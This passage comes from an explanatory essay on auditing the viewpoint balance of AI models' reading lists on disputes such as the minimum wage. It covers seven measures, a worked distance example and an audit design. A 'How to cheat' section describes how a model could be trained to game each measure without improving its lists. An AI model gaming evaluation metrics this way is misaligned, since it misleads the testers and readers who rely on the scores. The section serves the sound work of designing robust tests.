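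5. Check that every work exists. This step has the strongest support, because models invent many references when they work from memory and some invented ones have working links. A library catalogue or the publisher's page should show the same title and author. Finding the record doesn't show that the assistant described the book correctly, so the list-maker also needs to read its introduction or a reliable review to confirm which position it defends.

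6. State the criteria and the gaps. Researchers haven't shown that this helps readers, and models' accounts of their own criteria are unreliable. Facts that a reader can check are more useful than an assistant's explanation of its reasons. A list on Kashmir could state, for example, that all five books are in English, that two authors are Kashmiri, and that no book makes the case for independence. A reader who sees that last gap can ask for a book to fill it.

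## How to measure such a list

The simplest way to test whether a procedure produces fair reading lists is to compare them with lists that experts made. For *ACL-rlg*, Aubert-Béduchaud, Boudin and colleagues (2025) collected 85 expert reading lists from tutorials at computational linguistics conferences. Since 2021 the organisers have asked presenters to recommend 4 to 10 papers by a range of authors. The collected lists have 3 to 20 papers each, about eight on average, and include 662 different papers.

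For every tutorial, a PhD student, a postdoc and a senior researcher each wrote search terms and a request for an AI assistant, such as "Give me a reading list about computational analysis of political texts." Aubert-Béduchaud and colleagues entered the search terms into two academic search engines and sent the requests to language models, which answered from memory. They then scored the first 20 results by recall, the share of the expert's papers that they included.

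| System | Share of the expert's papers found |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, fixed output format | 8.2% |
| Google Scholar | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o, fixed output format | 6.7% |
| Semantic Scholar | 5.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 3.4% |

GPT-4o's score of 11 percent amounts to less than one paper on a list of eight. Even that may be too high, because GPT-4o may have seen some of the earlier lists in training. The models' scores dropped for tutorials from 2023, when GPT-4o's training data ended, while the search engines' scores did not. About a third of the models' references weren't in Semantic Scholar's index, and many of those were probably invented.

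A low score doesn't prove that a list is bad, though. Aubert-Béduchaud and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't verify what makes a good list in each field. Only some of the papers on an expert's list may be essential, and a different paper might teach the same thing. Each tutorial has only one list, so the dataset doesn't show how well a second expert would score. If two specialists typically agreed on one paper in eight, GPT-4o would be doing about as well as a specialist.

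Matching experts' lists also partly means matching their preference for famous papers. When the researchers took Semantic Scholar's top 100 results from the field's main archive and kept the 20 most cited, recall rose from 7.9 to 10.4 percent. On a contested topic, an expert who defends one position may also write a list that an expert on the other side would reject. It makes more sense to measure several properties of a list than to compare it with a single right answer.

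### Seven measures

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Existence rate | works that exist ÷ works listed |
| Coverage | positions with at least one real work ÷ positions in the dispute |
| Distance from a reference mix | half the sum, over all positions, of the absolute difference between the list's share and the reference share |
| Critic pairing rate | lists with a famous work and a named critic of it ÷ lists with the famous work |
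| Spread of languages or countries | 1 ÷ (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²), where each s is the share of one language or country |
| Relative fame | sum of the works' citation percentiles ÷ number of works |
| Overlap between runs | works on both lists ÷ works on either list, averaged over every pair of runs |

The spread is the inverse of the HHI, so a list split evenly between two languages scores 2. Relative fame uses each work's percentile among works on the same subject from the same year, so lists drawn at random would average about 50. The critic pairing rate and the overlap require several lists, while the other measures also work for a single list.

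### Where the distance comes from

The idea of comparing a list with a reference mix comes from research on news recommendation. Programmers have usually measured the diversity of a set of articles by how much the articles differ from one another. By that measure, an article about football and one about tax are more diverse than two articles that disagree about tax. *Recommenders with a mission* (2020) proposed five measures based on what news is supposed to do in a democracy, and Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2022), in *RADio*, rebuilt them around one formula. Each measure compares the articles a system recommends with something else:

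- Calibration compares their topics and difficulty with what the user has read before.
- Fragmentation compares the news events that different users see.
- Activation compares how emotional the articles are with how emotional the available articles are.
- Representation compares the mix of viewpoints with the mix in the available articles.
- Alternative voices compares the share of people from minority groups with their share in the available articles.

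For each category, let q be its share of the recommendations, p its share of the comparison set, and m the average of the two. The distance is

√[½ × sum of q log₂(q/m) + ½ × sum of p log₂(p/m)]

This measure is 0 when the two mixes are identical and 1 when they have no category in common. Half the sum of the absolute differences between their category shares has the same limits and is easier to calculate by hand, so it suits a short reading list better.

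Vrijenhoek and colleagues also give higher-ranked articles more weight, because people often stop reading partway down. The first article gets a weight of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on. On a list of nine works, the top one would account for 35 percent of the total weight, compared with 11 percent if all nine counted equally. That may be reasonable for reading lists too, since many people will read only the first book.

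The researchers tested the measures on six ways of recommending articles from Microsoft's news site, and the results show how rough such measures can be. They measured representation by counting mentions of politicians and parties, which doesn't show whether an article agrees with them. They treated anyone without a Wikipedia page as a minority voice. Random selection also had the largest distance on every measure, including representation, although random picks should resemble the available articles on average. Chance differences in short lists may be part of the reason, but the paper doesn't establish this.

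### An example on minimum wages

Economists have argued for decades about whether minimum wages reduce employment. Suppose an assistant recommends ten works on the question. The list and its reference mix are made up for illustration, but nine of the works are real:

- Little job loss (6 works): Card and Krueger (1994) on fast-food restaurants in New Jersey; Dube, Lester and Reich (2010) on neighbouring US counties; Cengiz and colleagues (2019) on low-wage jobs across the US; Bailey and colleagues (2021) and Derenoncourt and Montialoux (2021) on a US law of 1966 that extended the minimum wage; and Giupponi and colleagues (2024) on the UK.
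- Sizeable job loss (1 work): Kreiner and colleagues (2020) on young workers in Denmark.
- Effects that depend on the market (2 works): Harasztosi and Lindner (2019) on Hungary, and Azar and colleagues (2023) on US labour markets with few employers.
- Invented (1 work): a paper with a plausible title that doesn't exist.

The existence rate is 90 percent, and the coverage is 100 percent because each of the three positions has a real work. Leaving out the invented paper, the list's mix is 67, 11 and 22 percent. If the reference mix is 45, 25 and 30 percent, the distance is

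½ × (0.217 + 0.139 + 0.078) = 0.217, or about 0.22

About two of the nine works would therefore have to change position for the list to match. The *RADio* formula without the weights for rank gives almost the same result, 0.20.

All nine works are in English, so the spread of languages is 1. Six are about the United States and the other three are each about a different country, so the spread of countries is about 2.1. The list includes Card and Krueger's study but not David Neumark and William Wascher's well-known reply to it from 2000, so that study doesn't count towards the critic pairing rate. None of the seven measures shows that Attila Lindner co-wrote three of the nine works.

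A distance of 0.22 could easily arise by chance, so it isn't evidence that the assistant favours a position. Nine works drawn at random from a literature with the reference mix would be 0.19 away from it on average, and at least 0.22 away about 41 percent of the time. Twenty runs would give 180 works, and if those were independent draws, the average distance would fall to about 0.04. But if all twenty runs returned the same nine works, that would show only that users reliably get this mix. To show that the assistant prefers a kind of position, a tester would need to find the same lean on many topics.

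### How the reference mix changes the verdict

The example's distance rises to 0.33 if the reference is equal thirds and falls to 0.03 if it is a mix of 65, 10 and 25 percent. Real reviews of the minimum wage literature disagree by more than these two references do.

Dube and Zipperer (2024) reviewed 72 published studies from several countries in *Own-Wage Elasticity*. For each, they divided the percentage change in employment by the percentage change in the affected workers' average wage. A result of −0.4 means job losses cancelled about 40 percent of the workers' potential gain in earnings. They classified the 51 studies with results above −0.4 as finding either small job losses or job gains, 12 as finding large losses, and the remaining 9 as in between.

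*Myth or Measurement* (Neumark and Shirley, 2021) reviewed US studies published since 1992 and emphasized the sign of the effect rather than its size. It found that 79.2 percent of the estimates were negative, and 53.8 percent were negative and statistically significant at the 10 percent level.

Neither review has a category for effects that depend on the market, so the table uses only the seven works on the example list that take one of the other two positions. Six of them (86 percent) fall under little loss and one (14 percent) under sizeable loss. The table counts medium and large losses in Dube and Zipperer as "sizeable". It also counts negative and statistically significant effects in Neumark and Shirley, which is only a rough match because a significant effect can be small.

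| Reference mix | Little loss | Sizeable loss | Distance of the example list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dube and Zipperer, studies since 2010 | 80% | 20% | 0.06 |
| Dube and Zipperer, all published studies | 71% | 29% | 0.15 |
| Dube and Zipperer, studies before 2010 | 52% | 48% | 0.34 |
| Neumark and Shirley, US estimates | 46% | 54% | 0.40 |

The list has a larger share of works that find little job loss than any of these four mixes, so it leans the same way whichever mix is used for comparison, but the size of the lean varies. The list looks nearly balanced when compared with only recent studies, but lopsided when compared with Neumark and Shirley's review.

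### Who should set the mix

Citation counts are the easiest source for a reference mix, but a standard based on them would favor works that are already well known (the Matthew effect) and count criticism of a work as support for it.

A survey of experts avoids both problems, but the result depends on the question. The Kent A. Clark Center, which polls prominent economists, asked whether a US minimum wage of $9 would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs. Of the economists, 34 percent agreed, 32 percent disagreed and 24 percent were uncertain. The Washington Examiner's *Economists split on how $15 minimum wage hits jobs* reports a later poll of the same kind, on whether a $15 minimum would leave low-wage employment "substantially lower". In that poll, 26 percent agreed, 24 percent disagreed, and more were uncertain than chose either answer.

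An economist's answer could also depend on the proposed minimum wage. On the Kent A. Clark Center's page for the $15 poll, Daron Acemoglu comments that low minimum wages don't significantly reduce employment but higher ones probably do. A 2026 survey by the Employment Policies Institute found much more scepticism, but it concerned steep increases (Macias, 2026, *AOC-backed $30 minimum wage plan could backfire in unexpected ways, experts warn*). A list-maker could use any of these surveys to justify a different mix.

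Readers' opinions are a poor guide to the mix of views a list should include on a question of evidence. Many readers have opinions about the minimum wage but haven't read the studies. They also disagree about priorities, and research on employment can't settle that disagreement. In a March poll by Napolitan News Service (2026), 44 percent of US voters said it was more important to raise the minimum wage and 43 percent said it was more important to increase the number of entry-level jobs. Readers can still choose what a list is for. Someone preparing for a debate might want equal numbers of works from each side, whatever most studies find.

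A panel drawn from each side looks more promising. Dube and Neumark have long disagreed about minimum wages, but Dube's review with Zipperer and Neumark's with Shirley mostly agree on what individual studies found. Dube and Zipperer compared the 36 US studies that both reviews covered and found that the two teams had recorded the same sign for 33. The reviews differ mainly because they include different studies. Neumark and Shirley included another 33 studies that Dube and Zipperer left out, nearly all because the studies had no usable estimate of the effect on wages. Only 5 of these excluded studies found a positive effect on employment.

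Inclusion rules can also remove a position altogether. Dube and Zipperer exclude the Danish study by Kreiner and colleagues because it examines wages set by collective bargaining rather than by law. If the example list followed this rule, it would lose its only work on sizeable job loss. Their online database, described in *Minimum wage own-wage elasticity repository* (Dube and Zipperer 2025), now has 97 studies but covers only the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Canada. A mix based on this database would leave out all research on Brazil or South Africa.

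A panel could therefore agree on the labels and publish a separate mix for each set of inclusion rules. Each mix would need a date, because the literature keeps changing. City Journal's *Minimum Wage Defenders Proven Wrong?* (2026) shows that the minimum wage debate was still going in June 2026.

The choice also depends on the list-maker's standard of fairness. In an extended version of the *RADio* paper, Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2024) describe three mixes of viewpoints. Two resemble due weight and equal room, and the third gives rarer viewpoints more room than common ones. They don't think any of the three is best for every purpose. They also warn that the formula can't detect a skewed reference mix, so a list that copies the skew would get a perfect score.

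### How to cheat

Vrijenhoek and colleagues also worry that outsiders could learn to exploit such measures. A developer could do it as well, by training a model to score well without making its lists more useful. Each of the seven measures has a weakness:

- Existence rate: the model names only very famous works, or real works that have little to do with the subject.
- Coverage: it adds one weak or outdated book for a position it would otherwise leave out.
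- Distance: the tester merges or splits positions after seeing the list. Combining "little job loss" with "depends on the market" reduces the example's distance from 0.22 to 0.14 without changing a single work.
- Critic pairing rate: the model chooses a feeble critic, or drops the famous work so that the list no longer counts.
- Spread: it picks authors from five countries who all defend the same position.
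- Relative fame: it balances the most famous works with a few very obscure ones, which brings the average down to 50.
- Overlap: it swaps similar works at random, so the lists vary but none is better than before.

Some of these tricks show up in another measure. For example, a model that improves its existence rate by naming only famous works will also score higher on relative fame. Testers should therefore report the measures separately, because in a combined score a high existence rate could hide a missing position. None of the measures shows whether a work defends its position well, so someone who knows the dispute also has to read the lists.

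### Why the labels need human checks

Labelling thousands of works by position takes a long time, so a tester will probably want a language model to do it. Some works are easy to label. For example, according to the abstract quoted in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, Cengiz and colleagues found that minimum wages left the number of low-wage jobs "essentially unchanged".

Other labels depend on the definition, and on a list this short, one doubtful label can affect the distance more than the assistant's choice of works. Neumark and Shirley record an elasticity of −0.14 for the study by Bailey and colleagues, which is negative in sign but small on Dube and Zipperer's scale. If a model labelled it as sizeable job loss, the example's distance would fall from 0.22 to 0.11. Harasztosi and Lindner found that most Hungarian firms kept their workers, but that job losses were greater in industries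 where firms had trouble raising prices. If a model changed only that study's label, to little job loss, the distance would rise from 0.22 to 0.33.

Models also make mistakes that lean in one direction. For example, the judge used by Liu and colleagues measured a larger drop in disagreement than human labellers did. If a model tends to label criticism as support, a larger sample won't cancel out the error.

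Neumark and Shirley used a check that would work here too. For 57 of the 70 papers in their review, they emailed the authors and asked, in neutral terms, which estimate best captured the paper's conclusion. They received answers for 48. Most matched Neumark and Shirley's own choices, and the rest differed in both directions about equally. A tester could ask living authors which position their work defends, and have two people from opposing sides label the remaining works without knowing which assistant recommended each one.

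### An audit that would fill the gap

No one seems to have tested assistants' reading lists on contested topics with all of these measures. An audit could start with 24 disputes, half mainly about evidence and half mainly about values. For each one, researchers would ask in English and in two other languages that people use to argue about it. They would test four assistants, each with search on and with search off, and repeat every request 20 times:

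24 disputes × 3 languages × 4 assistants × 2 search settings × 20 runs = 11,520 lists

With five works per list, that makes 57,600 recommendations. If titles recurred as often as they did in Toro Isaza and Kopp's experiment, these would include about 4,300 different works. Checking and labeling them would be a lot of work, but a team could do it.

Researchers should settle the positions, the named critics and the reference mixes before they collect any lists. *D-RDW* (2025), a study of news recommendation, sets a useful example by printing target values beside its results. Vrijenhoek's *RADio-* offers simplified code for the distance measures.

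Several people should write the requests. In the *ACL-rlg* experiment, Google Scholar's recall ranged from 5.2 to 8.8 percent depending on who wrote the search terms, although GPT-4o's varied much less. The assistants should also answer in ordinary prose, since GPT-4o's recall was much lower when it had to use a fixed format. When search is on, the researchers need to record whether the assistant searched and which pages it opened, so that they don't mistake a list from memory for one from the web.

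A smaller set of requests could test how users can change the list. Some would ask a leading question, some would ask for 25 works instead of five, and some would ask directly for the best critic of a famous book. Comparing these with the neutral requests would show whether an assistant that omits critics can name them when asked.

The human baseline matters as much as the assistants' lists. For each dispute, at least two specialists from each side and two librarians with no stake in it should answer the same request independently. Each person should make the same number of lists so that no one's habits dominate, as one person's did among the experts in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*. The overlap between the lists of two specialists on the same side would show how much agreement to expect from knowledgeable people. University syllabi could provide a second baseline for subjects that many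 courses cover.

Researchers should calculate how concentrated each assistant's choices are before averaging across assistants, as Carragher did for news citations. Suppose two assistants each recommend the same five books every time, with no overlap between the two sets. Each assistant has a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of 0.20, but the pooled recommendations have an HHI of 0.10. The pooled figure understates the repetition that someone who uses only one assistant would see. Researchers should also compare each result with the result for random lists of the same length.

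Finally, the audit should test the lists on readers. Researchers could randomly assign newcomers different lists, give them a few weeks to read, and ask them to state the best argument for each position. Specialists from each side would then grade the answers without knowing which list each person had read. If readers with a low-distance list did no better than the others, the distance would be measuring something that matters little to readers.
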